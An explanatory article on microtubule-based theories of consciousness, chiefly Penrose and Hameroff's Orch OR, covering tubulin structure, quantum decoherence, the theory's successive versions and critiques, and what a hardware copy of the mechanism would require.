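# Microtubule theories of consciousness and whether their mechanism could be built in hardware

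## Microtubules, quantum states and the question

Microtubules are hollow protein tubes inside the cells of animals, plants and fungi, where they serve as scaffolding and as tracks for transport. Older writing calls the ones in neurons "neurotubules". A small group of theorists holds that consciousness depends on physical events inside these tubes. The best-known theory of this kind is orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), which the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff put forward in the mid-1990s. They hold that a conscious moment occurs when a quantum state spread over many microtubules collapses through an effect of gravity. Most neuroscientists and physicists reject the theory. If it or a related theory were true, consciousness would need a particular physical process, and one could ask whether a device made of the same protein, or of some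 other material, could carry out that process too.

### The tube and its ordinary work

Microtubules are built from tubulin, a protein made of two similar halves, α-tubulin and β-tubulin, bound together as a pair, or dimer. Dimers stack head to tail in columns, and the columns join side by side to form a cylinder. A microtubule usually has 13 columns and a diameter of 25 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), according to Nair, Saroj and Kunwar (2026) in *Emerging Roles of Tubulin Isoforms and Their Post-Translational Modifications*. *Structure Determination of Microtubules and Pili* gives a range of 10 to 16 columns. In the usual 13-column tube, α sits beside α and β beside β, except along one line, the seam, where α sits beside β.

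Each dimer is about 8 nm long. Zehr, Sun and colleagues measured a dimer spacing of 8.33 nm in human axons, the long output fibres of neurons (*Microtubules in the axon are GDP bound*, 2026). A micrometre of tube therefore holds about 120 dimers in each column and about 1,560 in total. Each half of a dimer has a mass of about 55,000 daltons, according to *Raman Spectroscopy Reveals Photobiomodulation-Induced α-Helix to β-Sheet Transition in Tubulins* (a dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom). A whole dimer therefore has a mass of about 110,000 daltons, and a micrometre of tube has a mass of about 172 million daltons.

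Microtubules have undisputed roles in living cells. They maintain the cell's shape and, when it divides, form the spindle that pulls the chromosomes apart. They also serve as tracks for motor proteins, which carry material along them. Each tube has a fast-growing end and a slow-growing end, and the direction a motor protein walks depends on this polarity. In axons, every tube's fast-growing end points away from the cell body. The motor protein kinesin walks that way with supplies for the synapses, and another, dynein, walks back towards the cell body. In dendrites, the branches that receive signals, the tubes point both ways, as *Cytoskeletal Proteins and Alzheimer’s Disease Pathogenesis* describes.

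Tubulin makes up about a tenth or more of the protein in mammalian brain tissue, compared with 3 to 4 per cent in a typical cell. But liver and skin cells have microtubules too, so anyone who ties consciousness to microtubules has to explain what is special about neurons. *Quantum effects in the brain* (Adams and Petruccione, 2019) reports Penrose and Hameroff's answer, which is that microtubules in dendrites and cell bodies form irregular networks. They argue that these microtubules could store information for a long time because attached proteins stop them from falling apart. In axons and in other cells the arrangement is more regular, which Penrose and Hameroff think is less suited to processing information.

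The measurements by Zehr and colleagues also matter to anyone who plans to build with tubulin. Dimers carry GTP, a small fuel molecule, when they join a growing tube, and then split it to GDP. In tubes assembled in a dish from purified brain tubulin, the split pulls the dimers closer together, to 8.17 nm, and leaves the tube unstable. The axonal tubes also carry GDP, yet they keep the wider spacing of the stable form. The difference is only 2 per cent, but it shows that a tube made in a dish cannot be assumed to match one in a neuron. The images also do not cover the dendrites nearest the cell body, where Penrose and Hameroff place their process, because the specimens were too thick there.

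### Quantum terms from one experiment

At the University of Vienna, Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues sent clusters of sodium metal through three gratings made of ultraviolet light (*Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats*, 2025). Each cluster was about 8 nm wide and contained more than 7,000 atoms. The first grating ionised and removed every cluster that crossed one of its bright bands, so only those that passed through the dark gaps remained. Confining a particle to a narrow gap makes its sideways momentum uncertain, so its quantum wave spreads out beyond the gap. By the second grating, the wave of a single cluster covered several gaps, which were spaced 133 nm apart.

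A cluster in that condition is in a *superposition*, meaning that its state combines several positions and no single path describes it. If we simplify to two neighbouring gaps, L and R, the state is aL + bR, where a and b are numbers whose squared sizes add up to 1. The chance of finding the cluster at a given spot further on is |aL + bR|². This expands to |aL|² + |bR|², as expected for a particle that took one gap or the other, plus a cross term that involves both. The cross term is the interference, which makes some spots more likely and others less likely than either gap alone would.

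The cross term survives only while the waves from L and R have *coherence*, a fixed phase relation in which the offset between their crests stays constant. The team looked for it by sliding the third grating sideways and counting the clusters that got through. The count rose and fell, with peaks about 22 per cent higher than troughs in the better runs. But ordinary particles on definite paths can also produce such stripes, because the light of the second grating bends their paths like a row of tiny lenses. The team therefore varied the power of that grating and compared the results with quantum and classical predictions. After one correction for imperfections, applied equally to both, only the quantum prediction fitted. Heavier clusters, of 400,000 daltons and up, gave much stronger stripes, but the team drew no quantum conclusion from them because the two predictions coincide at that mass.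 Claims about quantum effects in microtubules also have to rule out classical explanations for the signals they rely on.

A *qubit* is a two-state quantum system that serves as a unit of information. The cluster is a qubit if we consider only the states L and R. An ordinary bit is either L or R, while a qubit can have any allowed pair of values a and b. It is useful for quantum computing only while the phase between a and b lasts. In Orch OR, the tubulin dimer was the original candidate for the qubit.

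A stray gas molecule that hits the cluster in flight rebounds one way if the cluster is at L and another way if it is at R. Afterwards the cluster and molecule share a joint state, aL with the first rebound plus bR with the second, and neither has a state of its own. Physicists call this link *entanglement*. It shrinks the cross term by a factor that measures how alike the two rebounds are. If they are clearly different, the factor is zero and the stripes vanish, whether or not anyone looks at the molecule. This loss of the stripes is called *decoherence*. The phase still exists in the larger system of cluster and molecule, but in practice nobody can measure it there.

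Decoherence can be very quick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of Decoherence in Quantum Mechanics* (2003), a speck of dust a ten-thousandth of a millimetre in radius, floating in air, loses interference between positions 10⁻¹⁴ metres apart within a nanosecond. Within a microsecond, it loses interference between positions 10⁻¹⁵ metres apart, which is less than the width of a proton. Decoherence depends on shielding as well as size. With enough shielding, physicists have kept superpositions of different currents in superconducting devices much larger than atoms.

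The sodium cluster has the mass of about one and a half tubulin dimers and is about as wide as a dimer is long, so mass and size alone do not keep something as big as a protein out of a superposition. But the clusters came from a source at 77 kelvin (−196 °C) and flew through a vacuum at about a hundred-billionth of atmospheric pressure. The University of Vienna's *Record in Quantum Macroscopicity* gives their coherence time as 10 milliseconds. A microtubule, by contrast, sits in salty water at 310 kelvin, and water molecules constantly strike it.

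The *measurement problem* remains. A detector behind the third grating either registers a cluster or does not. But under the Schrödinger equation, which governs how quantum states change, a cluster in superposition and a detector end up in a joint superposition of "registered" and "not registered". Including the surrounding air and light only makes the superposition larger. Decoherence explains why we never see the two results interfere, but not why there is only one result. One can add hidden variables to the theory, interpret the superposition in a way that removes the difficulty, or change the equation.

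Collapse theories change the equation so that a large enough superposition ends on its own, even in perfect isolation. In a 2025 survey by *Nature*, only 4 per cent of researchers chose them as their favourite interpretation, according to Scientific American's *Largest-ever ‘superposition’ supersizes Schrödinger’s cat*. Penrose's proposal, objective reduction, is a collapse theory in which gravity is the cause. Whether a superposition is large enough depends on how much mass is in two places and how far apart those places are, and experiments differ greatly in both. In 2023 another team put a 16-microgram crystal, far heavier than any sodium cluster, into a superposition, but over a distance of only two billionths of a nanometre.

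### Consciousness, and how microtubules came into it

This section uses "consciousness" in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1974 sense: a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. There is something it is like to taste coffee or have a toothache, and presumably nothing it is like to be a coffee cup. Consciousness in this sense is different from intelligence or the ability to respond. A paralysed patient who wakes during surgery is fully conscious but responds to nothing. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the name "hard problem" to the difficulty of getting from a physical description to subjective experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* (2004) treats even the precise definition of consciousness as unsettled.

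Hameroff writes in *Research Overview* that he became interested in microtubules as a medical student in the early 1970s. While working in a cancer laboratory, he watched them separate chromosomes during cell division and wondered whether their lattice of dimers worked as a molecular computer. He then trained in anaesthesiology at the University of Arizona, where his head of department persuaded him that the way to understand consciousness was to find out how anaesthetic gases switch it off while sparing other brain activity. His book *Ultimate Computing* (1987) argued that microtubules process information inside neurons, but it contained no theory of quantum collapse. When someone asked him how this processing would explain consciousness, he had no answer, and the questioner recommended Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989).

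Penrose, by contrast, had a proposed mechanism but no place in the brain where it could happen. He had argued, from a theorem by Kurt Gödel about the limits of formal proof, that conscious understanding is more than computation, and he had proposed a new kind of quantum collapse as its source. Hameroff suggested microtubules as the site. The two met in 1992 and published joint papers in the mid-1990s. *Consciousness in the universe*, their later review (Hameroff and Penrose, 2014), still describes orchestrated quantum processes in microtubules that both correlate with and regulate the activity of synapses and membranes.

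The theory combines two ideas that originated separately, so either could be right without the other. Microtubules might process information without gravitational collapse, and gravity might collapse superpositions throughout nature but have nothing to do with minds.

Adams and Petruccione write that Orch OR was "largely dismissed" because scientists thought quantum effects were unlikely to survive in warm, wet tissue. Hameroff concedes that the early criticism was harsh but maintains that experiments, including some on anaesthetics, have since supported the theory. The neuroscientist Michael Wiest also argues this in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*. Adams and Petruccione take a position between the critics and the defenders. They think research on photosynthesis has weakened the general objection that living tissue is too warm and wet, and that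 other evidence against Orch OR now carries more weight. The theory remains a minority position, but its defenders make claims that can be tested in a laboratory.

### Reproducing a process and simulating it

A program can simulate a refrigerator by computing, second by second, how the coolant evaporates and condenses and how cold the milk gets. Even if the program is accurate to a tenth of a degree, it doesn't cool any milk. A second refrigerator with a different coolant, and with aluminium pipes instead of copper ones, does cool milk because a fluid really evaporates and condenses in it. It *reproduces* the process of the first. A process can be reproduced in a different material as long as that material can do what the process requires.

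Simulating some processes reproduces their results. A program that simulates a pocket calculator, for example, produces real sums. Much of the disagreement over conscious machines is about whether consciousness is more like addition or more like cooling milk, which a simulation cannot do. Functionalists hold that a mental state depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of, so they think consciousness is more like addition. If Penrose and Hameroff are right, it is more like cooling, and a computer simulation of microtubules would not be conscious.

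In the Vienna experiment, the team calculated how a quantum beam should behave and also produced the beam, and only the sodium in the beam was ever in a superposition. Quantum computers are harder to classify because their qubits are in real superpositions. A quantum computer that modelled a microtubule would therefore reproduce part of the process and simulate the rest. Whether the reproduced part is the one that matters for consciousness depends on the theory.

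### The order of the work

Someone who wanted to copy the mechanism in a device would have five things to do, and the order matters.

1. Specify the mechanism. A builder needs to know what is in superposition, how much of it there is, how long it has to last and what ends it. "Quantum effects in microtubules" is too vague to build.
2. Check that brains have it. If living neurons turn out not to run the process, one could still build the device, but the reason for expecting consciousness from it would be gone.
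3. Choose a material. Tubulin is the obvious first choice, because it is what neurons use. Another material might hold a quantum state far better and still lack some property that the theory requires.
4. Build it, and keep it working under conditions in which the process can run. For the sodium clusters that meant deep cold and a near-perfect vacuum, and it took the team two years to see a signal.
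5. Test it. Instruments can show whether the physical process is taking place, much as the stripes did in Vienna. They cannot show directly whether there is anything it is like to be the device, so that part of the test has to rest on indirect evidence and on how far one trusts the theory.

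## What Orch OR says a copy would need

Hameroff and Penrose have changed important parts of Orch OR since the 1990s, so a builder who wants to copy its mechanism has to choose a version first. Their 2014 review gives the most detailed account of how a conscious moment is supposed to come about, but in it they call their numbers "extremely rough" and expect the real mechanism to be much more sophisticated than anything they can propose.

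### One cycle, step by step

The process takes place in a neuron's dendrites and cell body while the neuron adds up its inputs, before it either fires or doesn't.

A signal at a synapse lets calcium into the dendrite, and the calcium activates an enzyme called CaMKII. The enzyme has six arms on each side, spaced to fit the hexagonal pattern of dimers in a microtubule's wall, and it can attach phosphate groups to the dimers it touches. Hameroff and Penrose think synapses could write information into the microtubule this way, six bits at a time.

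Each dimer also has a dipole, an uneven distribution of electric charge. In the simplest version of the theory, the dipole can point one of two ways. Neighbouring dipoles influence each other. Some dimers enter a superposition of both dipole states and become entangled with their neighbours, and the superposition spreads along the tube and into other tubes. All this follows the Schrödinger equation, so the process is deterministic up to this point and an algorithm could in principle calculate it.

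Microtubule-associated proteins (MAPs) attach to the microtubule wall at particular sites and link one tube to another. In Orch OR, they are also supposed to tune the superposition without ending it, which is the "orchestration" in the theory's name.

As more dimers join, the two alternatives differ more in where their mass lies. Penrose measures this difference by the gravitational self-energy, E_G. If one alternative is simply the other shifted sideways, E_G is the energy needed to pull two copies of the mass from full overlap to the shifted position against the gravity between them. The superposition lasts for a time τ ≈ ħ/E_G, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, so displacing more mass makes it collapse sooner. Hameroff and Penrose calculate that a superposition lasting 25 milliseconds needs about 20 billion dimers. The time is an average, as in radioactive decay, and any single collapse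 may come earlier or later.

In the collapse, all the entangled dimers settle into definite states together. According to the theory, a moment of experience occurs, and the resulting pattern of states influences whether the neuron fires. Then the cycle starts again. Hameroff and Penrose originally put the rate at about 40 cycles a second to match gamma waves, which are brain rhythms of 30 to 90 cycles a second. They regard these waves as the best measurable correlate of consciousness.

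That timetable leaves no time for the microtubules to interact with the rest of the cell. They have to be isolated while the superposition grows, but they also need periods of contact to take in signals and pass on results. Hameroff and Penrose therefore propose that quantum and ordinary phases alternate about 40 times a second. But a full cycle at that rate lasts 25 milliseconds, the same time they allow for the superposition alone. Either the superposition has to be shorter, which requires more mass, or the cycle has to be slower.

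Hameroff and Penrose rely on recordings by Naundorf and colleagues from the cortex of awake animals to argue that microtubules affect firing. In the standard model, a neuron fires when its membrane voltage reaches a fixed threshold, but in these recordings the threshold varied considerably from one spike to the next. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that microtubules cause some of this variation. The recordings are consistent with such an influence but don't show that it exists.

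### Why the collapse is supposed to be an experience

If Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem is right, the brain must use some physical process that no algorithm can reproduce. He thought the only serious candidate was the collapse of quantum states, because physics has no accepted account of how it happens. In his view, a non-computable influence, from a law nobody has yet written down, helps select the outcome of a collapse, so the outcome is not purely random.

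Hameroff and Penrose propose that quantum collapse happens by itself and that a conscious moment is a special kind of collapse. This reverses the proposal of some early quantum theorists that a conscious observer causes collapse. Hameroff and Penrose find a precedent in the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who held that the world consists of brief events, each with at least a trace of experience.

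The word "special" is needed because, if Penrose's proposal is correct, collapses happen everywhere all the time. A superposed object usually becomes entangled with the air, water or light around it, and most of the displaced mass is then in the surroundings. The superposition reaches the threshold quickly, and the surroundings make the outcome random. Hameroff and Penrose attribute a "proto-conscious" event to each of these collapses, an experience without content or meaning. For full consciousness, they say, the superposition has to carry organised information and reach the threshold through its own mass. Like any ordinary matter, a device that failed to meet these conditions would still produce collapses, and even proto-experience.

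Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, object that none of this explains how a physical event gives rise to a feeling. They ask which collapse would correspond to the redness of red. This is a form of Chalmers's hard problem, which other physical theories of consciousness also face. In 1995, the philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland disputed both the theory's biology and its Gödel argument. If the Gödel argument fails, Penrose loses his main reason for looking to collapse to explain consciousness.

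Hameroff and Penrose treat the simplest form of experience as a basic feature of the world that, like mass, spin or charge, isn't derived from anything else. This position is coherent, but physicists include charge in their theories because it helps predict how particles move, and adding proto-experience to a collapse doesn't yet yield a comparable prediction. The position also leaves open how billions of dimers come to share a single experience. Wiest argues that entanglement solves this, because an entangled state is physically one thing. Ma and Wang accept that entanglement helps with the unity of experience, but they think it leaves the particular qualities of experience unexplained.

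They also ask why 40 collapses a second should feel like a continuous stream. The defenders have some evidence on this point. Wiest and Puniani (2025), in *Conscious active inference II*, cite backward masking, in which a second image shown a fraction of a second after the first can keep people from seeing the first. They take this to mean that the brain gathers information over a short window and then settles on one perception. Either a quantum collapse or an ordinary neural threshold would produce such a step, as Wiest and Puniani acknowledge, but they think a classical model can't explain why the neurons that cross the threshold should be the conscious ones.

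### From protein shapes to electron spins

In *Quantum computation in brain microtubules?* (1998), Hameroff proposed a qubit based on the shape of a protein. The protein is a dimer that switches between two forms, for instance by tilting one of its halves about 30 degrees. In his model, a pair of electrons in a small, oily pocket inside the protein controls the switch. The pocket was supposed to shelter the electrons by excluding water. If the pair was in a superposition of two positions, the whole protein would be in a superposition of two shapes.

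Critics concentrated on the switching. In *The Penrose-Hameroff Orchestrated Objective-Reduction Proposal for Human Consciousness is Not Biologically Feasible*, McKemmish and colleagues identified coherent, rapid switching between shapes as a requirement of the model. They argued that only the splitting of GTP could power these changes, and that driving microtubules this way would use too much energy and release too much heat. They also pointed out that the mobile electrons in a benzene ring already spread over the whole ring, so they don't have two separate positions to switch between.

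Hameroff and Penrose agreed with much of this. They wrote that their earlier descriptions and pictures of large shape changes had been unintentionally misleading, and that a single ring cannot act as a switch. In the 2014 version, the information is in dipoles shared among many rings. These rings belong to amino acids such as tryptophan, and in the model they line up in paths that wind around the microtubule from dimer to dimer. All the dipoles along a path can point one way or the other, or be in a superposition of both, so the qubit is now a path through many dimers.

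This answers the objection about heat, but it makes the last step of the cycle harder to explain. A protein that changes shape can push on its neighbours or let go of them. If only the electrons have shifted, something else has to turn the result into a change in the neuron's firing, and Hameroff and Penrose don't say what.

In the same review, they say they now favour magnetic dipoles. An electron has a property called spin, which makes it behave like a tiny magnet, and the spin's two opposite directions can serve as the two states of a qubit. Atomic nuclei can have spin too, and their spins sometimes remain undisturbed by their surroundings for a long time, which makes them attractive for sustaining a quantum state.

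Collapse under Penrose's rule requires displaced mass. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that if an electron's charge shifts by a nanometre, a nearby carbon nucleus moves by a few femtometres (millionths of a nanometre), about the diameter of the nucleus, and they calculate E_G from that movement. For spin, they concede that the effect on the nuclei is "less clear". If flipping a spin hardly moves any nuclei, E_G stays close to zero and the superposition may never reach the threshold for collapse. They estimate that an isolated electron in a superposition might take thousands of years to collapse. A builder who chose spins for their stability would also have to find a way to make them move matter.

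### Beat frequencies

Twenty-five milliseconds is a very long time for a quantum state to last in warm tissue. In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose suggested that the superposition might not need to last nearly that long. They drew on reports from Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group at the National Institute for Materials Science in Japan that single microtubules conduct electricity unusually well at certain frequencies, several of them in the megahertz range (millions of cycles a second).

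The idea resembles what happens when two piano strings are slightly out of tune. Together they produce a note that swells and fades at a rate equal to the difference between their frequencies. A quantum state with energy E oscillates at the frequency E/h, where h is Planck's constant. If a system is in a superposition of two states with slightly different energies, E₁ and E₂, the chance of finding it in one of two locations also rises and falls. In the simplest case the chance is

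P(t) = ½[1 + cos(2πft)], with f = |E₁ − E₂|/h.

With frequencies of 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz, f is 40 cycles a second, the rate of a gamma wave.

Hameroff and Penrose then change the outcome of a collapse. The system now ends up in an ordinary, non-quantum oscillation between the two locations at the slow frequency f, rather than in one of them as in the original proposal. The collapse determines only where in its swing the oscillation begins. The quantum state can therefore end long before one slow cycle is complete. They suggest that it might need to last only a ten-millionth of a second, and elsewhere in the review they mention a hundred-millionth.

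These figures conflict with Hameroff and Penrose's assumption, in the same argument, that the superposition lasts much longer than one fast oscillation. At 10 megahertz, one oscillation takes a ten-millionth of a second. Their longer figure equals one oscillation, and their shorter figure equals a tenth of one. To satisfy the assumption, the superposition would have to last for many oscillations, perhaps a millionth of a second or more, which is still far less than 25 milliseconds.

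The slow oscillation also has to continue after the quantum state has gone. At 40 cycles a second, one cycle takes 25 milliseconds, and the review does not explain what keeps the oscillation going for that long or what keeps different systems in step. Hameroff and Penrose compare the systems to violinists who all play the same note but are not in phase. But gamma waves are synchronised across large areas of the brain, and signals that are out of phase mostly cancel. A million oscillators with random timing produce only about a thousand times the signal of one, compared with a million times if they are in step.

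Hameroff and Penrose present the idea as tentative and acknowledge that nobody has yet properly extended Penrose's rule to warm systems. The idea makes the device easier to build in one respect, because the quantum state can be brief. But a shorter-lived state requires a larger E_G, and therefore a bigger device.

### What the recent restatements change

Ma and Wang use a collapse time of a ten-millionth of a second and about 10¹⁵ dimers, one ten-thousandth of those in the brain. The fast version of 2014 used as many as 10¹⁸. Ma and Wang say the beats originate in the dendrites, where neighbouring microtubules point in opposite directions and might oscillate at slightly different frequencies.

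More importantly, the theory no longer has one preferred timescale. Bandyopadhyay's group has reported similar patterns of resonance at frequencies from thousands to trillions of cycles a second, and recent accounts describe collapses at many of these rates reinforcing and interfering with each other. Ma and Wang consider coherence times as short as a trillionth of a second workable for the theory. But if the number of dimers needed rises in proportion as the time falls, their figures imply that a time this short would require 10²⁰ dimers, about ten times the 10¹⁹ they estimate are in the brain.

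There is still no agreement about what the qubit is. Wiest and Puniani describe it in terms of electric dipoles and their electromagnetic field. Sergi, Messina and colleagues (2025), in *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, emphasise oscillations of the outer electrons in the rings and mention spin only in passing. *Neuronal Microtubules and Radiofrequency Waves* describes the qubit in terms of dipoles, without any change in tubulin's shape, and keeps the old rate of about 40 collapses a second. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, a review from 2026, still describes the qubit as a change in tubulin's shape, an idea Hameroff and Penrose had abandoned more than a decade earlier.

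### How the tubes are put together

Grush and Churchland's best-known biological objection was that patients remain conscious while taking colchicine, a gout drug that stops microtubules from reassembling. Hameroff and Penrose replied that colchicine doesn't cross from the blood into the brain, and that microtubules in neurons don't constantly fall apart and reassemble. They add that animals given the drug directly into the brain show severe cognitive impairment and an apparent loss of consciousness. Their reply answers the objection about gout patients. The animal results are weaker support for Orch OR, because neurons also need microtubules for transport and would probably malfunction without them even if the theory were false.

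A more specific dispute is about how the dimers line up. The usual arrangement, with its single seam, is called a B-lattice. Hameroff and Penrose favour the A-lattice, in which α-tubulin sits beside β-tubulin all the way round and there is no seam. The winding paths then continue without a break and repeat every 5 or 8 dimers, a geometry they consider best for quantum computing. One of the theory's predictions, published in 1998, was that dendrites in the cortex would contain mostly A-lattice microtubules.

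Critics point out that microtubules from mouse brains are mostly of the B type. Hameroff and Penrose reply that these tubes have several seams, where α sits beside β as in the A type. In a tube of 13 columns, four seams would make nearly a third of the 13 boundaries between columns A type. They also cite preliminary evidence from Bandyopadhyay that tubes can switch between the two forms. They suggest that even rare, short-lived A-lattice patches might be sufficient, and that the B-lattice might also work, though less efficiently.

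The reply preserves the theory by giving up most of the prediction. It also fits poorly with the winding paths, because a path that goes all the way around the tube has to cross all 13 boundaries, and a patch would carry it only part of the way. However, the mouse results don't establish what structure the tubes in the relevant dendrites have. Someone building a device could avoid the dispute by making A-lattice tubes, if that proved possible, but the device would then have a structure that may be uncommon in the brain it was meant to copy.

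### From one neuron to many

No single neuron has enough tubulin for a collapse in 25 milliseconds. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that a neuron contains about a billion tubulin dimers and expect only a small fraction to take part. If the fraction is a thousandth, about 20,000 neurons have to share one quantum state. The theory also requires a shared state because the colour, shape and sound of what we perceive at one moment are represented by neurons in different parts of the cortex.

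In the original proposal, the state spreads through gap junctions, small channels that connect the interiors of neighbouring cells. Neurons joined this way can synchronise their voltages, and several studies since 1998 have linked gap junctions to gamma waves. Hameroff and Penrose count this in the theory's favour, but an electrical connection between two cells is enough to explain the synchrony, as it would be between two wired circuits. When they reviewed their predictions in 2014, they listed as untested both quantum tunnelling across gap junctions and quantum correlations between microtubules on either side.

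They also allowed that gap junctions might not be necessary, citing preliminary evidence from Bandyopadhyay that separated microtubules can become entangled. Wiest and Puniani propose that light from superradiance could travel along axons and entangle microtubules in different cells. In superradiance, many molecules emit light together and faster than any would alone. Experimenters have observed signs of it in microtubules at room temperature, but superradiance within a sample of protein doesn't show that light entangles microtubules in different neurons.

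Proponents of Orch OR also cite brain scans by Kerskens and Pérez, who interpreted an unusual signal in conscious volunteers as a sign of entanglement. At least one critic disputes that interpretation, and Kerskens and Pérez did not trace the signal to microtubules. Under Orch OR, a device would need some way to put all its elements into one entangled state, but it would not need gap junctions or axons.

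### What orchestration would have to do

In Closer to Truth's *Penrose-Hameroff’s Orchestrated Objective Reduction*, Penrose explains that "orchestrated" means the whole system has to be organised globally, so that the different collapses make a large difference to the network of neurons. He describes what orchestration should achieve, but not how a builder could achieve it.

Sergi and colleagues list resonance, synaptic activity, membrane voltage, MAPs, CaMKII, calcium waves and the splitting of GTP as the things that are supposed to do the orchestrating. Although they are sympathetic to the theory, they report finding no theoretical or computational study of how synapses, voltages or calcium would control the quantum states in microtubules. They compare orchestration to pendulum clocks on a shared wall, which gradually synchronize because each clock's vibrations reach the others through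 the wall.

The wall can synchronise the clocks because each clock shakes it, but a similar response in a MAP would destroy coherence. If the MAP moved differently depending on a dimer's state, it would carry a record of that state, and coherence would be lost just as it is when a gas molecule rebounds from a sodium cluster. The cell therefore has to act on the quantum state while being almost undisturbed by it. Engineers do something similar when they control qubits with laser or microwave pulses, but nobody has shown that a protein attached to a microtubule can do it.

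Sergi and colleagues offer a mathematical framework in which one could study the question. They write the total energy of the system as

H_T = H_Q + H_C + H_QC,

where H_Q covers the quantum part, H_C the ordinary part and H_QC the interaction between them. From these terms one can calculate how both parts change over time. Orchestration would be in the last term, which would have to specify, for example, how much a given rise in calcium alters a dipole. They leave it as a general symbol, so the framework can't yet predict what a microtubule would do.

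### The specification

Orch OR does not require tubulin. Hameroff and Penrose call it conceivable that creatures on the surface of a neutron star might have conscious moments of the kind the theory describes. A copy in another material is therefore possible in principle, as long as it meets six conditions.

1. *A suitable two-state element.* It has to hold information, exist in a superposition and become entangled with others like it. The theory is vague here, because its authors have proposed protein shapes, electric dipoles and spins, and recent accounts still differ.

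2. *Coherence until the threshold.* The superposition has to last until Penrose's rule ends it. The theory gives numbers, but they range from half a second down to a hundred-millionth of a second in the 2014 review, and further still in later accounts. Slower collapses are allowed too. Hameroff and Penrose think that a worm-like animal with 300 neurons might have managed one in under a minute, though they expect that its experience would have been dull.

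3. *Enough displaced mass.* This is the most precise requirement. The rule is τ ≈ ħ/E_G, and the main worked example has 20 billion dimers, with their carbon nuclei displaced by 2.5 femtometres, collapsing in 25 milliseconds. The answer depends heavily on how one models the mass inside the nuclei.

4. *Isolation.* It isn't enough for the superposition to last. Its own mass has to bring about the collapse, because otherwise the surroundings make the result random. The theory states this as a principle but sets no limit on how much the surroundings may contribute to E_G.

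5. *Orchestration.* Something has to feed information into the superposition and shape it without destroying it. The theory names candidate proteins and signals but gives no equation for their effect and no measure of how much organisation is enough. This is the most serious gap, because orchestration is supposed to distinguish a conscious collapse from the proto-conscious ones that happen everywhere.

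6. *A route from outcome to behaviour.* The states left by the collapse have to change what the system does next. For neurons, the theory points to the firing threshold and, over longer periods, to the strength of synapses. It doesn't say how large the effect should be or how a shift in electrons or spins would produce it. Ma and Wang report experiments by Bandyopadhyay's group in which changing the resonance of microtubules altered the firing of cultured neurons, but other laboratories have yet to confirm that the effect is reliable and that it involves the quantum states Orch OR requires.

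## What other microtubule theories say a copy would need

Two of Orch OR's hardest conditions are that a quantum state must stay coherent until it reaches the collapse threshold and that enough mass must be displaced. Both come from the theory's claim that gravity collapses the state. Several other theories give microtubules a role in the mind without assuming that gravity causes collapse, and the oldest of them require no quantum state.

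### Tubulin as a cellular automaton

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at the same time, each by a fixed rule that depends only on the cell and its neighbours. In the best-known example, John Conway's Game of Life, shapes move across the grid even though the rule only describes how a single square changes. *On discovering functions in actin filament automata* traces the idea that tubulin works this way to designs by Hameroff and Rasmussen in the late 1980s.

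Each dimer is a cell with two states. According to *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will*, it has six nearest neighbours in the microtubule wall. The states could be the two directions of the dimer's dipole. If we write the directions as +1 and −1, a simple rule of this kind is

s(t + 1) = sign[w₁s₁(t) + w₂s₂(t) + … + w₆s₆(t)],

where s₁ to s₆ are the neighbours' states at time t and each weight w depends on where that neighbour sits. With equal weights, a dimer with four neighbours at +1 and two at −1 will be at +1 on the next tick. Unequal weights can make patterns travel along the tube.

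A builder would need to know the actual rule that determines a dimer's next state from its current state and those of its six neighbours. The seven dimers have 2⁷ = 128 possible arrangements, and the rule must give a next state for each, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Dipole physics narrows the choice, but the rules in use come from models, not from recordings of dimers switching.

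Hameroff (2022), in *Consciousness, Cognition and the Neuronal Cytoskeleton*, describes simulations in which two of these automata, linked by MAPs that passed states between them, learned without being given the right answers. The simulations show that such a network can learn if tubulin behaves as the model assumes. He also points out that the single-celled *Paramecium* swims, finds food and learns without any synapses, and he credits its microtubules. But this behaviour doesn't show that its microtubules compute, because *Paramecium* also has ion channels in its membrane, and electrical signals through them reverse the beat of its cilia when it bumps into something.

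### What the capacity figure assumes

Hameroff compares two estimates of the brain's computing power. The usual one multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ synapses each and by 10² operations a second, which gives 10¹⁶ operations a second for the whole brain. The other counts how often tubulin dimers switch. If a neuron has 10⁹ dimers and each switches 10⁷ times a second, that neuron alone performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, and the brain performs 10²⁷. Hameroff's range for dimers per cell starts at 10⁷, so the figure for one neuron could be a hundred times lower.

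The multiplication is correct, but the switching rate is an assumption. It comes from a proposed collective vibration of the dipoles, named after the physicist Herbert Fröhlich, for which Hameroff takes 10 megahertz as an example. In the simulations this vibration acts as a clock, which only limits how often the cells can change. Each dimer would perform ten million operations a second only if, at every tick, it took one of two distinct states and its neighbours influenced which one.

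Energy is another constraint. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. In *Cytoskeletal Signaling* (2012), Craddock, Tuszynski and Hameroff estimate that the brain uses 5 × 10²⁰ molecules of ATP, the cell's main fuel, each second, and that each molecule releases about 20 kT. At 10²⁷ operations a second, one ATP molecule would have to power two million operations, but its energy is enough to erase at most about 29 bits.

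The rule above erases information, because many arrangements of neighbours lead to the same next state. If every operation erased one bit, the brain's entire fuel supply would support about 1.4 × 10²² operations a second, roughly 1/70,000 of the claimed figure. A system that kept enough information to run backwards could avoid this limit, but the theory would have to explain how tubulin does that. Even the lower figure is about a million times the estimate from synapses, so the energy argument reduces the claimed figure but doesn't refute the idea behind it.

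The number of possible tubulin states is also a poor measure of useful capacity. Wiest makes the same point about neurons. A hundred neurons that are each either on or off have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, but a standard model of associative memory with a hundred units reliably stores only 15 or 20 patterns.

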